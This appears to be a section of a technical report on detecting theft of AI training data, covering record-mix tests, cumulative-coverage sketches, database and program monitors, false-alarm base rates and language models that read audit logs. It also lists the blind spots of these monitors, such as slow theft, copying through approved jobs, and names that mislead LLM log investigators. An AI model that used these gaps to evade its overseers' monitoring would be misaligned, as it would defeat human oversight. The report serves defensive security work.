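Counting by customer requires a label that shows which customer each record belongs to. Business databases usually have a column for this, but shards of training text often don't, and the access log of an object store shows at best which part of which file a program read. The owner of the data can keep a separate index that maps each position in a shard to a customer, much as Mixtera's central server indexes the source and licence of every record. The monitor can then look up which customers' records a program read without opening the records.

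Labelling the data requires deciding how to treat records that involve more than one customer. Two companies may appear in one conversation, and a program that removes duplicates may keep one copy of a document that two customers uploaded. If the index gives such a record only one owner, the monitor will undercount the other's records.

The monitor also needs a record of which customers each employee usually works for. A support engineer who works for customer A may take 95% of their reads from A and 5% from B every day. If both customers are the same size, a day with those shares reversed looks just as skewed as a normal day when each is compared with the whole store. Compared with the engineer's own baseline, a normal day scores zero and the reversed day scores 3.8 bits.

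A lawsuit between two suppliers of AI training data illustrates the difficulty of recognising a query filtered by customer. Scale AI, which labels data for AI developers, sued its rival Mercor and a former Scale executive, Eugene Ling, in federal court in San Francisco on 3 September 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), Scale alleges that Ling downloaded more than 100 documents to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor, and that a significant portion concerned one large customer, whom the suit doesn't identify. Scale also alleges that Ling approached that customer on Mercor's behalf before leaving Scale.

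These were business documents, including customer strategies, not training data. They could still have been valuable to a competitor, since some of Scale's biggest customers had reportedly begun to leave after Meta bought 49% of the company that June.

Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha replied that the company had no interest in Scale's trade secrets. Midha said Ling had told Mercor about old documents in a personal Google Drive, and that Mercor had never accessed them and had offered to have Ling destroy them. Scale's spokesperson answered that this would destroy key evidence, according to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025). Law360's *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025) lists one news story about the case, which covers the filing of the suit. There appears to be no public report of a ruling, settlement or dismissal.

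If the allegations are true, a limit on volume would not have caught the theft, because 100 documents is a small download. A test for an unusual mix of documents might not have done much better. Ling was Scale's head of engagement management, so reading about one large customer may have been part of the job, and the news reports don't include Ling's normal reading or the exact share of documents about that customer. The use of a personal Google Drive would have been a clearer signal than the choice of documents.

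### Sensitivity filters

A thief may also pick out the most damaging records across all customers, such as those containing passwords or medical details. The monitor can detect this only if each record is classified by sensitivity.

Harel and colleagues proposed *M-score*, a measure of how much harm an insider could do with a set of tabular data. They call this potential for harm *misuseability*. Eng explains the calculation, which starts with a score for each record:

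record score = min(1, sum of sensitivity weights) / k

Experts set a weight for each sensitive value, and k is the number of people in the full table who share the record's identifying details, such as job, city and gender. A record is more dangerous if it could belong to only one person. The score for the whole set is

M = n^(1/x) × highest record score,

where n is the number of records and x, which must be at least 1, controls how much the quantity matters.

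Eng works through an example with four patients from a table of seven. One is a male lawyer in Edmonton with HIV. The weights for his disease, medication, age and first diagnosis are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.4, a total of 2.5, which the formula caps at 1. One other man in the table has the same job and city, so k is 2. Dividing 1 by k gives the record a score of 0.5, the highest of the four. With x = 1, the set scores 4 × 0.5 = 2. With a very large x, the number of records hardly matters and the score falls to about 0.5. The full table scores 7 with x = 1 and about 1 with a very large x.

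M-score has a serious weakness as a test for filtering, because it ignores every record score except the highest. An engineer who opens 2,000 records, one of them dangerous by chance, gets the same score as a thief who opens 2,000 records that are all as dangerous as that one. Eng makes a related criticism with a table of 100 records, of which 99 score 0.0001 and one scores 1. With x = 1, any ten records that include the dangerous one have an M-score of 10, against 100 for the whole table, so they seem to hold a tenth of the danger. If the record scores are added up instead, the ten records hold 99% of it. A later measure, L-Severity, adds up the record scores, so it is more suitable for separating the engineer from the thief.

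The weights take experts a lot of work to produce. *Eliciting domain expert misuseability conceptions* (2011) compares asking experts to score whole records directly with asking them to compare records in pairs. The pairwise method did better in a field study, but it requires 45 comparisons for 10 values and 4,950 for 100.

With free text, software also has to find the sensitive parts first. *TM-Score*, by Vartanian and Shabtai, extends misuseability scoring to text. *An Internal/Insider Threat Score for Data Loss Prevention and Detection* warns that automated systems that scan outgoing traffic for sensitive data have a high false-positive rate. It proposes comparing the sensitivity level the software infers with the one the user assigned, and looking for people whose labels often differ from the software's. This would presumably reveal someone who marks confidential files as public before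 sending them out.

All of these scores estimate harm, not the chance that a read is theft. A fraud investigator may open highly sensitive records all day as part of the job. A security team can use the scores to decide which alarm to investigate first, but it still needs a baseline for the reader's role to decide whether a read is unusual.

### Topic filters

Topics are harder to count because a document doesn't usually come with a correct topic label. A classifier has to assign one, and its mistakes weaken the test.

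The 0.5% in the earlier sample of 2,000 records could be a topic instead of a customer. If the classifier recognises 90% of the documents on that topic and wrongly includes 2% of all others, it will label about 49 documents in a random read, of which only 9 belong to the topic. The standard deviation of the count rises to about 6.9. A read with 40 genuine documents on the topic will produce about 75 labels, which is 3.8 standard deviations above the average for a random read. With perfect labels, the same read was more than nine standard deviations above average.

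Broad categories also make a filtered query harder to recognise. Olmo 3's pipeline uses 24 topics, so a thief's target, such as one branch of chemistry, would be a small part of a much larger topic. If that topic makes up 5% of the store, a random read of 2,000 documents contains about 100 from it, with a standard deviation of 9.7. Thirty extra documents on the thief's subject raise the count to 130, which is only about three standard deviations above the average.

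A classifier's consistent mistakes do less damage than random ones. If it always files battery chemistry under cooking, a thief who collects papers on batteries will appear to read an unusual amount about cooking, so the skew is still detectable.

Some searches select documents on a topic without naming it. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts on similar subjects have similar lists. A reader can submit one document and ask for the 2,000 nearest to it. The query then contains only a list of numbers, so a wording-based detector has almost nothing to analyse. A result-based monitor could divide the embeddings into groups in advance and apply relative entropy to the groups, or measure whether the returned documents lie unusually close together. Both ideas follow from the method for tables, but neither has a measured error rate for this kind of search.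 Because such a search always returns closely related documents, the monitor would have to compare it with other searches rather than with random reads.

A thief can also avoid sending the store a filtered query by downloading whole shards and selecting documents afterwards. This hides the topic the thief wants but increases the amount of data downloaded, unless the shards are already sorted by topic, as they are in some pipelines.

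### Filtered reads with a good reason

Kul and colleagues imagine a teller at a bank in Buffalo withdrawing a large sum for a client from California. This could be fraud, or the client may have just moved and need the money for a house. The database doesn't contain the information needed to tell which.

Four kinds of work regularly require filtered reads of AI data. Some training jobs also read only chosen rows or columns, but their configuration should specify which ones.

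| Work | Usual filter | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion request | One person or customer | A request that names them, and deletion of the same records |
| Debugging | Records that a failing job used | The job's own list of those records |
| Safety review | Dangerous or private content | A verdict on each record opened |
| Curation | Topic, source or quality | A new filter or a new version of the dataset |

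Of all legitimate reads, those made for a deletion request look most like theft of one customer's data. Under European data protection law, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, and the company normally has a month to respond. A program then has to find every record about that person, so all of its reads concern one subject. It is easy to check whether those records were then deleted. If the program read 5,000 records and the store deleted the same 5,000, the reads fit the request. If the records are still there a month later, someone should find out why the program read them.

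An engineer debugging a jump in the training loss should mostly open the samples that the model had just read, which an investigator can list from the seed. In a well-shuffled run, those samples should come from many customers. An engineer who says they are debugging a jump but opens only one customer's records therefore needs a further reason, such as evidence that the customer's files are corrupt.

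Safety reviewers may search for weapon instructions, abuse or leaked passwords, so their reads will score high on any measure of sensitivity. A review normally leaves a decision on each record, such as keep, remove or edit. If a reviewer opens 500 records and 20 have no decision, the work may be unfinished, but if only 12 have a decision, the review doesn't explain most of the reads.

For all of these jobs, a written request is better evidence if it existed before the read and came from somebody other than the reader. Its scope also has to match the read, since a request about customer A doesn't explain reads of customer B's records. A useful measure is the share of the records read that the request covers. If it covers 1,900 of 2,000, the remaining 100 may be the result of an imprecise search, unless they all belong to one other customer.

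Curation is harder to check because curators often don't know in advance what they will need. A researcher who suspects that a model is weak at tax law might search for tax documents, read a few hundred and decide that the dataset already has enough. The search then produces no new filter or dataset version that would explain the reads. The investigator may have to ask the researcher what the search was for and check whether the documents left the approved workspace.

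## What happens when a theft is split into small reads or done through an approved job?

Most of the tests described so far examine one query, one job or a short period. A patient thief can pass them by taking very little data in each read. Someone who controls an approved job can also pass them by letting the job read its data as usual and copying the data afterwards.

### Cumulative coverage

Suppose an account reads 0.1% of a dataset every day and never reads the same record twice. After 100 days it has read 10%. In the store of a million support conversations, that is 1,000 conversations a day and 100,000 in total. An alarm set at 1% of the store per day would never go off.

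*Towards Mechanisms for Detection and Prevention of Data Exfiltration by Insiders* (Bertino and Ghinita, 2011) describes the same weakness in databases. Basic filters at the time raised an alarm when one query returned too many records or bytes, so an insider could avoid them by getting the same data with several smaller queries. The paper suggests looking for side effects of the splitting, such as queries that only count the matching records before the reader fetches any. In a training store this would be weak evidence, because a curator checking whether the dataset has enough tax documents would also start by counting them.

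A more direct approach is to add up the reads. *Cumulative coverage* is the share of a dataset's distinct records that an account has read since a chosen date:

C(a) = |R(a)| / N

R(a) is the set of records that account a has read since then, and N is the number of records in the dataset. For a group of accounts, the monitor combines the sets before counting:

C(group) = |R(a₁) ∪ R(a₂) ∪ … ∪ R(aₖ)| / N

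A group's coverage counts each record once, however many accounts read it. If five accounts each read 2% of the store, the group's coverage is 10% if they all read different records and 2% if they all read the same ones. If each account picks its records at random, coverage is about 9.6%.

The monitor has to choose which accounts to group. Useful groups might be all the accounts of one person, or all the accounts that connect from one machine. A group containing every account in the company would be useless, because the company as a whole reads everything.

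High cumulative coverage is also normal in some jobs. An annotator who checks 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a day will cover 9.5% of the data in 100 days (1 − 0.999^100), almost as much as the thief. That total would stand out only if others in the same role usually read much less, as with support engineers who each work for a few customers.

### Counting distinct records with a small sketch

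To compute cumulative coverage exactly, a monitor has to remember every record that each account has read. Even at one bit per record, Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents would take 1.2 GB per account, or 12 TB for 10,000 accounts. Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues, in *HyperLogLog*, give a method that estimates the count from a few kilobytes. It stores a *sketch*, a short summary that the monitor updates after each read:

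1. A hash function turns the record's identifier into a random-looking string of bits. The same identifier always gives the same string.
2. The first 14 bits of the string select one of 2^14 = 16,384 small counters, called registers.
3. The program finds the position of the first 1 in the remaining bits. For 0001…, the position is 4.
4. The register keeps the highest position it has received so far.

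Only one string in 16 has its first 1 in position 4, and only about one in a million has it in position 20. High values therefore suggest that the account has read many different records. Reading a record again produces the same string, which leaves the register unchanged. The estimate combines all the registers:

E = α × m² / Σ 2^(−M[j])

Here m is the number of registers, M[j] is the value in register j, and α is a correction factor of about 0.72. The standard error is about 1.04/√m, which for 16,384 registers is 1.04/128, or 0.8%. For an account that has read 100,000 records, the estimate will be within about 1,600 of the true number 95% of the time.

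*HyperLogLog in Practice* (Heule, Nunkesser and Hall, 2013) adapts the method for a Google data-analysis system that counted distinct items about 5 million times a day. The adapted version uses 64-bit hashes and six bits per register, so a sketch with 16,384 registers takes 12 KB. Storing one sketch for each of 10,000 accounts would take only 123 MB.

They also improved the estimates for small counts, which matter here because most people read few records. The basic formula gives nearly 12,000 for an empty sketch. For counts below about 11,500, they instead use m × ln(m/V), where m is the number of registers and V is the number that are still zero. An annotator who has read 2,000 records should leave about 14,500 registers at zero, which gives an estimate of about 2,000.

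To merge two sketches, the monitor keeps the higher value in each register. With only four registers, it might look like this:

| Sketch | Register 1 | Register 2 | Register 3 | Register 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Account B | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| A and B together | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The bottom row is exactly the sketch one account would have produced by making all the reads itself, provided both sketches used the same hash function. Sketches from different days merge in the same way, so a monitor could save one sketch per account per day, about 4.5 MB a year, and merge any 100 days. It has to keep the daily sketches because it can't subtract a day from a merged sketch, whose registers don't keep the lower values.

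Merging can also show whether accounts are dividing up a dataset. If five accounts each read 20,000 of the million conversations at random, together they should read about 96,100 different conversations, compared with 100,000 if they never overlap. The difference is more than four times the typical error of the estimate. But software that gives each annotator a separate batch would also prevent overlaps, so the investigator needs to know how the organisation assigns the work.

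### What the count leaves out

A sketch does not store which records were read, so a thief who has taken all 5,000 conversations of one customer has the same cumulative coverage, 0.5%, as somebody who has read 5,000 unrelated ones. A separate sketch for each customer would distinguish the two cases and would take about 2.4 MB per account for 200 customers.

A HyperLogLog sketch also loses the order of the reads, because the same items produce the same sketch in whatever order they arrive (*New cardinality estimation algorithms for HyperLogLog sketches*, 2017). A monitor therefore still needs the full log to compare reads with a predicted trace.

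Small overlaps between the records that different accounts read are hard to measure. Suppose two accounts each read 100,000 records and have 500 in common. The monitor can estimate the overlap by adding the two counts and subtracting the merged count, but the merged count alone has a typical error of about 1,600 records.

If the log contains only shard names, the sketch can count distinct shards but not distinct records. After a data loader completes an epoch, its cumulative coverage stays at 100% and gives no further information about that account.

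### Linking queries over time

DBSAFE, the database monitor that Sallam and colleagues built, checks each query separately. Two members of that team later extended the approach to cover behaviour over time.

*Detection of Temporal Insider Threats to Relational Databases* (Sallam and Bertino, 2017) describes a detector that tracks how often a user reads data. Earlier detectors checked which tables a user read and how much data came back, but could not detect whether the user was reading more often than before. The new detector builds a profile of each user's access pattern, compares later accesses with it in real time, and logs any mismatch for investigation. For example, if a report normally reads a customer table once a night, running the same query every hour would not fit the profile, even though each query looks normal on its own.

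The following year, *Detection of Temporal Data Ex-Filtration Threats to Relational Databases* (Sallam and Bertino, 2018) addressed insiders who combine the results of several queries. Its method looks for unusually large retrievals in a single query, a sequence of queries, or a whole session, from connecting to the database to disconnecting. Sallam's dissertation, *Anomaly Detection Techniques for the Protection of Database Systems Against Insider Threats*, brings the work together and also tracks how often users refer to particular tables and rows.

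The team tested the 2017 method on OLTP-Benchmark, a set of standard workloads for measuring transaction database performance. Both papers' abstracts call the techniques "very effective" but give no detection rate or false-positive rate. Benchmark workloads are probably more regular than people's work, which would make unusual reads easier to detect.

Both methods can miss slow theft. A session total resets at each new connection, so a thief who reads 1,000 conversations a day may never have an unusual session. A frequency profile compares the account with its own past, so if the theft was already under way when the profile was built, the monitor treats the extra reads as normal. Cumulative coverage would keep rising in both cases.

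### How long a monitor should remember

In *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, Beadles and Cain (2026) measured how the length of the time window examined affects detection. They used CERT r5.2, an artificial set of company logs with 2,000 normal users and 99 malicious ones. The logs cover logins, files, e-mail, web use and removable devices. Their software learns to reproduce normal windows of activity and flags windows that it reproduces badly. It handles whether there was any activity in each hour separately from how much there was.

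Their main score, PR-AUC, combines the share of malicious windows found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. For long attacks, the score rose from 0.703 with 12-hour windows to 0.906 with 96-hour windows. For short attacks, it fell from 0.752 with 24-hour windows to 0.551 with 32-hour windows. A monitor may therefore need to use windows of several lengths at once.

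Some of the rise for long attacks could come from the scoring, because PR-AUC tends to be higher when more windows are malicious, and a longer window is more likely to overlap an attack. But a second measure that doesn't depend on the share of malicious windows also rose, from 0.722 to 0.902, so the improvement seems real. The scores are probably too high, though, because Beadles and Cain combined the two kinds of evidence using the weights that worked best on the test data.

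They also scored each six-day period using only its most suspicious days. Using the top two days gave a PR-AUC of 0.836, and using three lowered it to 0.768, so most of the evidence in these attacks came from about two days. A theft of 0.1% a day might not produce any days that look so suspicious, and a method that relies on the most extreme days would then have little evidence to use.

Remembering suspicions for longer has a cost as well. In Canale's simulation, each warning about an account raises its risk score:

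new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − w)

Here w is the weight of the warning. The risk score halves every six hours, and an alarm normally requires a score of 0.7. Four warnings of weight 0.3 within a few minutes bring the score to 0.76. If the same warnings arrive once a day, the score never gets above about 0.31, because nearly all of the previous day's score has gone. Even if the score took 24 hours to halve, it would level off at about 0.46. In Canale's tests, increasing the halving time from one hour to 24 raised false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day.

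Cumulative coverage avoids part of this problem because it counts the records somebody has read, not warnings. Someone who has read a record has still read it months later, so the organisation can keep the count for a year without treating every old oddity as a current suspicion. It still has to allow for honest readers, whose totals also grow.

### When the read is legitimate and the output is not

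Suppose a data loader reads the right shards in the right order, at its usual speed, but the program also saves a copy of the data somewhere it shouldn't. The store's access log will contain exactly the same entries as for an honest run, so comparing it with the predicted trace will show no difference. The amount of data read will also match the amount of training done, because the job did train a model.

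As with staged data, the log ends when the data is transferred out of the store. Bertino and Ghinita argue that the database is the best place to look for early signs of theft because it is close to the data, uses one well-understood query language and records each user's role. These advantages don't help if the theft requires no unusual query. They also recommend combining the database's warnings with records from the network and the operating system, which matters most when the theft is done through an approved job.

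A *program profile* describes what a program normally does with the data it has read. *An Anomaly Detection System for the Protection of Relational Database Systems* (Fadolalkarim, Bertino and Sallam, 2020) describes AD-PROM, which uses such profiles to monitor programs that use databases. Attackers can take over a trusted program by inserting code or by making its existing code run in a different order, which often changes the calls it makes to software libraries and the operating system. AD-PROM tracks the calls that handle data from the database.

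Before monitoring begins, AD-PROM analyses the program's code to find the paths that execution and data can take. It also runs the program and uses the recorded calls to train a *hidden Markov model*. This type of model assumes that the program moves through stages that the monitor can't observe directly, each of which makes some calls more likely than others. The probability of a series of calls is

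P(c₁, …, c_T) = Σ ∏ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) × P(cₜ | sₜ)

where cₜ is the call at step t, sₜ is the hidden stage, and the sum covers every possible series of stages. Suppose a tokenising program is finishing a shard, and in past runs 99% of its calls at that stage wrote to the shard and 1% wrote to an error file. A call that sends the text over the network would have a probability close to zero, and so would any series of calls containing it.

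Fadolalkarim and colleagues report high accuracy and very low false-positive rates for AD-PROM. *Probabilistic Program Modeling for High-Precision* reports that an earlier system, STILO, which uses code analysis to set up its hidden Markov model, was up to 28 times as accurate as the best existing detector based on such a model. Analysing the code may help because it contains every legitimate path through the program, while recorded runs usually miss some, such as the response to a full disk.

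Both systems are best suited to detecting a program that starts behaving differently from its own code. If an engineer who is allowed to edit the loader adds code that copies the data, the next profile will include the copying as normal behaviour. To catch this, the organisation would have to compare the new profile with the old one, ask about any new route for the data, and check that the running program came from reviewed code. This could be a lot of work in a training team, where engineers change the code constantly and much of it is in Python, which is hard to analyse without running it.

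The operating system can supply a similar profile from outside the program. *You Are What You Do* (2020) presents ProvDetector, which records each program's activity in the core of the operating system and looks for behaviour that differs from that program's earlier runs. It can catch malware that hides inside a trusted program, but it may also flag a legitimate software update.

### Output and network records

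An *output record* lists the files a job wrote, with their sizes and locations. Training produces fairly predictable files. The weights of an 8.3-billion-parameter model take up 16.6 GB at two bytes per parameter, so a second file of that size would need an explanation. The 50 MB of conversations from one customer would add only 0.3% to the 16.6 GB. A check that allowed a 1% difference would miss them, but one that calculated the exact size of every expected file could find them.

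Outbound-traffic records show where the cluster sent data and how much it sent. They are most useful when training machines rarely need to contact the outside world. Bertino and Ghinita warn that insiders often move data to another machine inside the organisation first, so the data may leave from a machine that never read the store. They propose requiring explicit approval for every transfer across the organisation's boundary, and enforcing this rule in a layer that an insider can't bypass even after gaining control of the network.

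An investigator has to join records from different machines and programs to follow data between them. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) turns Linux audit logs into a graph that links programs, files and network connections, then asks language models to find the links that look like exfiltration. In a training cluster, such a graph might link a shard to the loader, then to a new file, a second program and finally an outside address.

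A legitimate run may contain a similar path, however. If the loader reads 1,000 shards and sends its speed to an outside dashboard, the graph connects all 1,000 shards to that dashboard. This shows only that the data could have gone there. The byte count narrows the possibilities, since 2 MB of traffic can't contain a 10 TB dataset, but it could contain 200 support conversations of 10 kB each.

In Canale's simulation, with a limit of ten false alarms a day, linking the records of related people, machines and programs raised the share of attacks detected from 62% to 81% among those that left evidence in several layers of the company's systems, and from 63% to 66% among those that left evidence in only one. The links depend on good records of who owns what. Without the list of employees' devices, a person's laptop and account looked unrelated, and false alarms rose by 64%.

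Canale's detectors did much worse on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. These records came from a single source and had no ownership lists. Within the same limit, the detectors found the test attack team's activity only once.

### What stays invisible after joining the records

Some thefts would not produce an unusual entry in any of these records. For example, a reviewer can photograph a screen while doing assigned work. The reads are approved, no program writes a file, and nothing crosses the network.

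An approved output can also carry training data. A finished model may have memorised passages of its training text, and an error report may quote real customer records. If the file has the expected size and goes to the expected place, somebody has to examine its contents to find that data.

The owner's logs also don't cover what happens to data after it reaches an approved recipient. When a developer sends data to a supplier, the developer's logs record a permitted transfer. If a thief then copies the data from the supplier's systems, as happened with the Uber drivers' details at Fireworks, only the supplier's logs can show the theft.

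Group coverage has a similar limit, because a monitor can combine only accounts that some evidence connects. If ten people with no recorded link each take a different 1% of a dataset, each total may be normal for that person's role. Nobody will calculate their combined coverage of 10% unless other evidence suggests that the accounts belong together.

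## How many alarms would be correct?

A detector can catch most thefts and still raise almost nothing but false alarms, because theft is so rare. Suppose a training store has 100,000 read sessions a month, where a session is one unbroken run of reads by one account, and ten of the sessions are thefts. A detector that catches 87% of thefts with a false-positive rate of 15%, as one version did in the graduate-admissions test by Mathew and colleagues, would raise about 9 correct alarms and 15,000 false ones. An investigator who opened one at random would have about one chance in 1,700 of finding a theft. In general,

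share of alarms that are correct = (T × d) / (T × d + H × f),

where T is the number of thefts, H is the number of honest sessions, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Correct alarms a month | False alarms a month | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9 | 15,000 | 0.06% |
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 9 | 9 | About half |

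For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.009%. DBSAFE's better classifier had a rate of nearly 32%. Catching more thefts hardly helps. Even if a detector caught all ten at a 15% false-positive rate, only one in 1,500 alarms would be correct. Ten thefts a month is also a lot. With one a month, about one in 17,000 of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

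The best published false-positive rate comes from Google. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used to look for insider threats since 2018. The researchers tested it on 15 employees who volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Each day, the system ranked everyone in the company by how unusual their reads were. Analysts who checked the top ten people each day would find three or four of the 15 volunteers.

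Ten checks a day in a company of more than 100,000 people amounts to a false-positive rate below 0.01%. But over two weeks, only about one in 40 of the roughly 140 checks would find an attacker, and the system would miss most attackers. Real attackers are presumably much rarer than 15 in two weeks.

### Combining signals

An investigator can do better by combining several weak signals. The *likelihood ratio* of a signal is the share of thefts that show it divided by the share of honest sessions that show it. If the signals are independent, the ratios multiply:

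odds of theft after the signals = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

In the example, the odds before any signal are about 1 to 10,000. The first row below uses the rates from above, and the other two rows are invented.

| Signal | Thefts that show it | Honest sessions that show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual mix of records | 87% | 15% | 5.8 |
| Unfamiliar destination | 60% | 0.5% | 120 |
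| No matching scheduled job | 70% | 2% | 35 |

The product of the three ratios is about 24,000, which raises the odds of theft to 2.4 to 1. A session with all three signals would therefore have a 71% chance of being a theft. If the scheduler lists a matching job, the third signal is absent and its ratio becomes 30% divided by 98%, or about 0.3, which lowers the chance of theft to about 2%.

The simple product is usually too optimistic because honest sessions tend to show these signals together. An engineer who moves data to a new cluster by hand may read an odd mix of records and send them to a new address without a scheduled job. About 75 honest sessions a month would show the first two signals. If 40% of those also lack a scheduled job, compared with 2% of honest sessions overall, there will be 30 false alarms a month instead of 1.5. The chance that an alarm is correct then drops from 71%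 to 11%. Among sessions that already show the first two signals, the lack of a scheduled job has a likelihood ratio of only 1.75.

An organisation can measure this overlap by counting how often ordinary sessions show all three signals, which requires no examples of theft. Measuring how often thefts show all three together is harder.

Requiring several signals also misses more thefts. If the three signals are independent among thefts, only 3.7 of the ten will show all three. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company in which one careless employee puts a password in a code change and does nothing else unusual. A rule that required two signals could never catch this, so Flynt added a separate scan for exposed passwords. A training store might similarly need an immediate alarm for a few events, such as a copy of the whole dataset going to a personal account.

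### Why research work is hard to baseline

Many false alarms come from real changes in people's work, so measuring the baseline more precisely will not remove them. If a laboratory has 500 researchers who each start a new project every four months, 125 projects start each month, and each time the researcher may suddenly read datasets they have never opened. New employees have no past reads to compare with. Datasets change too, as Meta's tables did. Before a deadline, many people at once may read more data and work later.

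Facade deals with some of this by comparing people with their colleagues instead of with their own past behavior. It describes each person by whom they meet, whose code they review and who shares their managers or budget, and each file or table by who has opened it before. Neural networks turn both descriptions into lists of numbers, and the further apart the lists are, the more suspicious the read.

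Google had too few real attacks to train on, so the team made artificial examples by pairing one person's reads with another person's description. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model of this kind ranks reads by their *lift*:

lift = P(person and file together) / (P(person) × P(file))

A low lift is suspicious. Suppose tax documents make up one in 10,000 of all reads but one in ten of the tax team's reads. The lift for a member of that team is one in ten divided by one in 10,000, or 1,000, so reading a tax document looks normal even though the documents are rarely read overall. If they make up one in a million of another team's reads, the lift for that team is 0.01.

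Facade updates each person's description daily, so it can handle new staff and people who change teams. A model trained on data that ended a year before the test did about as well as a recent one, despite Google's many reorganisations. The system also drops alarms when several people with similar colleagues read similar things at about the same time, which should reduce false alarms caused by deadlines and new projects. For requests to internal websites and services, dropping these alarms cut the false-positive rate more than twentyfold at the strictest settings.

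But Facade would leave large gaps in the monitoring of a training store. It ignores the first read of a new file because nobody has opened the file before. It does not cover service accounts or AI agents, which have no meetings or managers. It also can't detect a theft of files that closely match the thief's job, so a curator could copy the dataset they curate without looking unusual.

### What the test data can show

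Few organisations publish logs of real thefts. Sabir and colleagues reviewed 92 studies of exfiltration detectors and found that 49% used real data, but 82% used data that other researchers could not obtain. Homoliak and colleagues mention that the CERT division at Carnegie Mellon University keeps a database of more than 1,000 real insider cases. Case histories can show how insiders behave, but testing a detector also requires logs of the thefts.

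Researchers often use CERT's artificial logs instead. Kantchelian and colleagues criticise them because a program generated the ordinary activity by random sampling, which makes it much more predictable than real work. Detectors may therefore raise fewer false alarms in tests on these logs than they would in a large company.

*Chimera* (2025) tested how realistic the logs look. Five security experts rated 100 entries from each of several datasets on a scale of 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78, compared with 4.25 for logs of real people in a competition. One CERT e-mail consisted of jumbled passages about the ballet *Sylvia*. However, CERT's working hours were more realistic than those in the competition, whose participants were active around the clock.

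*Chimera* also used AI agents to simulate staff at a technology company, a financial firm and a medical institution, and tried four detectors on the logs. The best detector on CERT had an F1 score of 0.955 on that dataset. (F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) When the same detector was trained on CERT and tested on the simulated financial firm, its score fell to 0.464. The other three detectors flagged everything. A detector can therefore score well on CERT and do much worse on other logs. *Chimera*'s logs are simulated too, so these results don't show how the detectors would do in a real company.

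Attacks made up 30% of those test cases, far more than in any real company. Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) had the same problem in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*. They tested on stretches of CERT activity, 46% of which were malicious, and they warn that their precision does not reflect the real rate of malicious activity. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate would be right in 88% of its alarms on such a test, but in only 0.09% if one session in 10,000 were a theft.

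Small tests leave a lot of doubt as well. If a detector catches all ten thefts in a test, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that its false-positive rate is below 0.009% would take about 33,000 honest sessions without a false alarm. A busy training store could record that many in under two weeks, so an organisation can measure false alarms fairly well on its own logs. It can't measure detection that way, and staged thefts show only whether the detector catches the methods the testers thought of.

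The Google volunteers acted more like real thieves because they chose their own methods, and one of their four targets was AI research, including unpublished papers and model weights. But they were not allowed to take any data out, so the test gives little evidence about copying. With one check per 100,000 events, Facade would find four of the volunteers' actions, all involving a hardware product. None of these tests included a data loader reading shards in a shuffled order.

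### Language models that read the logs

A language model can read file names, commands and messages that a simple count would ignore. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* tested language models in June 2026 with AuditBench, a set of 51 short scenarios from Linux and Windows machines. The four tasks were to decide whether an alert was real, and to find signs that an attacker was keeping access, moving to other machines or taking data out. The results below are for scenarios from a public log collection made by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

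| Model | Thefts found | False alarms when looking for theft | Harmless log sections judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 12 of 145 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 2 | 0 | 12 of 145 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 of 2 | 4 | 24 of 145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 of 2 | 10 | 115 of 145 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 of 2 | 22 | 116 of 145 |

The models were much better at finding thefts than at dismissing false alerts. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised 22 false alarms for theft in only eight minutes of computer activity. The benchmark reports this as a false-positive rate of 0.04% because it divides the 22 by the roughly 60,000 log lines from those eight minutes. GPT-5 raised no false alarms, but a model that averaged three every eight minutes, or 540 a day, would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. Newer models would probably do better, but it would take a much longer test to show that.

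The researchers staged five thefts to test the models. GPT-5 found all five and raised three false alarms, while GPT-5 mini found three and raised four. GPT-5 mini's F1 score for finding theft rose from 0.12 to 0.62 when the instructions described typical theft methods and ruled out harmless sources such as temporary files. The researchers had refined these instructions partly by looking at mistakes on the benchmark's own scenarios, so some of the gain may not carry over to other logs.

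Different models rarely made the same mistake. Across all four tasks, 350 false positives were each made by only one or two models, and 19 by four or five. Requiring several models to agree might therefore remove many false alarms, although the benchmark did not test this or measure how many real attacks it would miss. But in 18 of the 19 shared mistakes, the models relied heavily on names, such as a scheduled task called "clear_logs". A thief could presumably exploit this by giving a copying program a harmless-sounding name.

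Flynt's simulation, which covers 51 days and 2,904 records, shows how models judge people. The scored part has two guilty employees. Ten models first decided whom to investigate and then gave a verdict on each suspect. In a quiet period before anyone had done anything wrong, most models picked out one of 48 innocent employees, while Llama 3.3 70B picked out 39. Llama's final verdicts still earned an F1 score of 0.80, the same as those of seven other models, so the difference would not have shown in that score alone.

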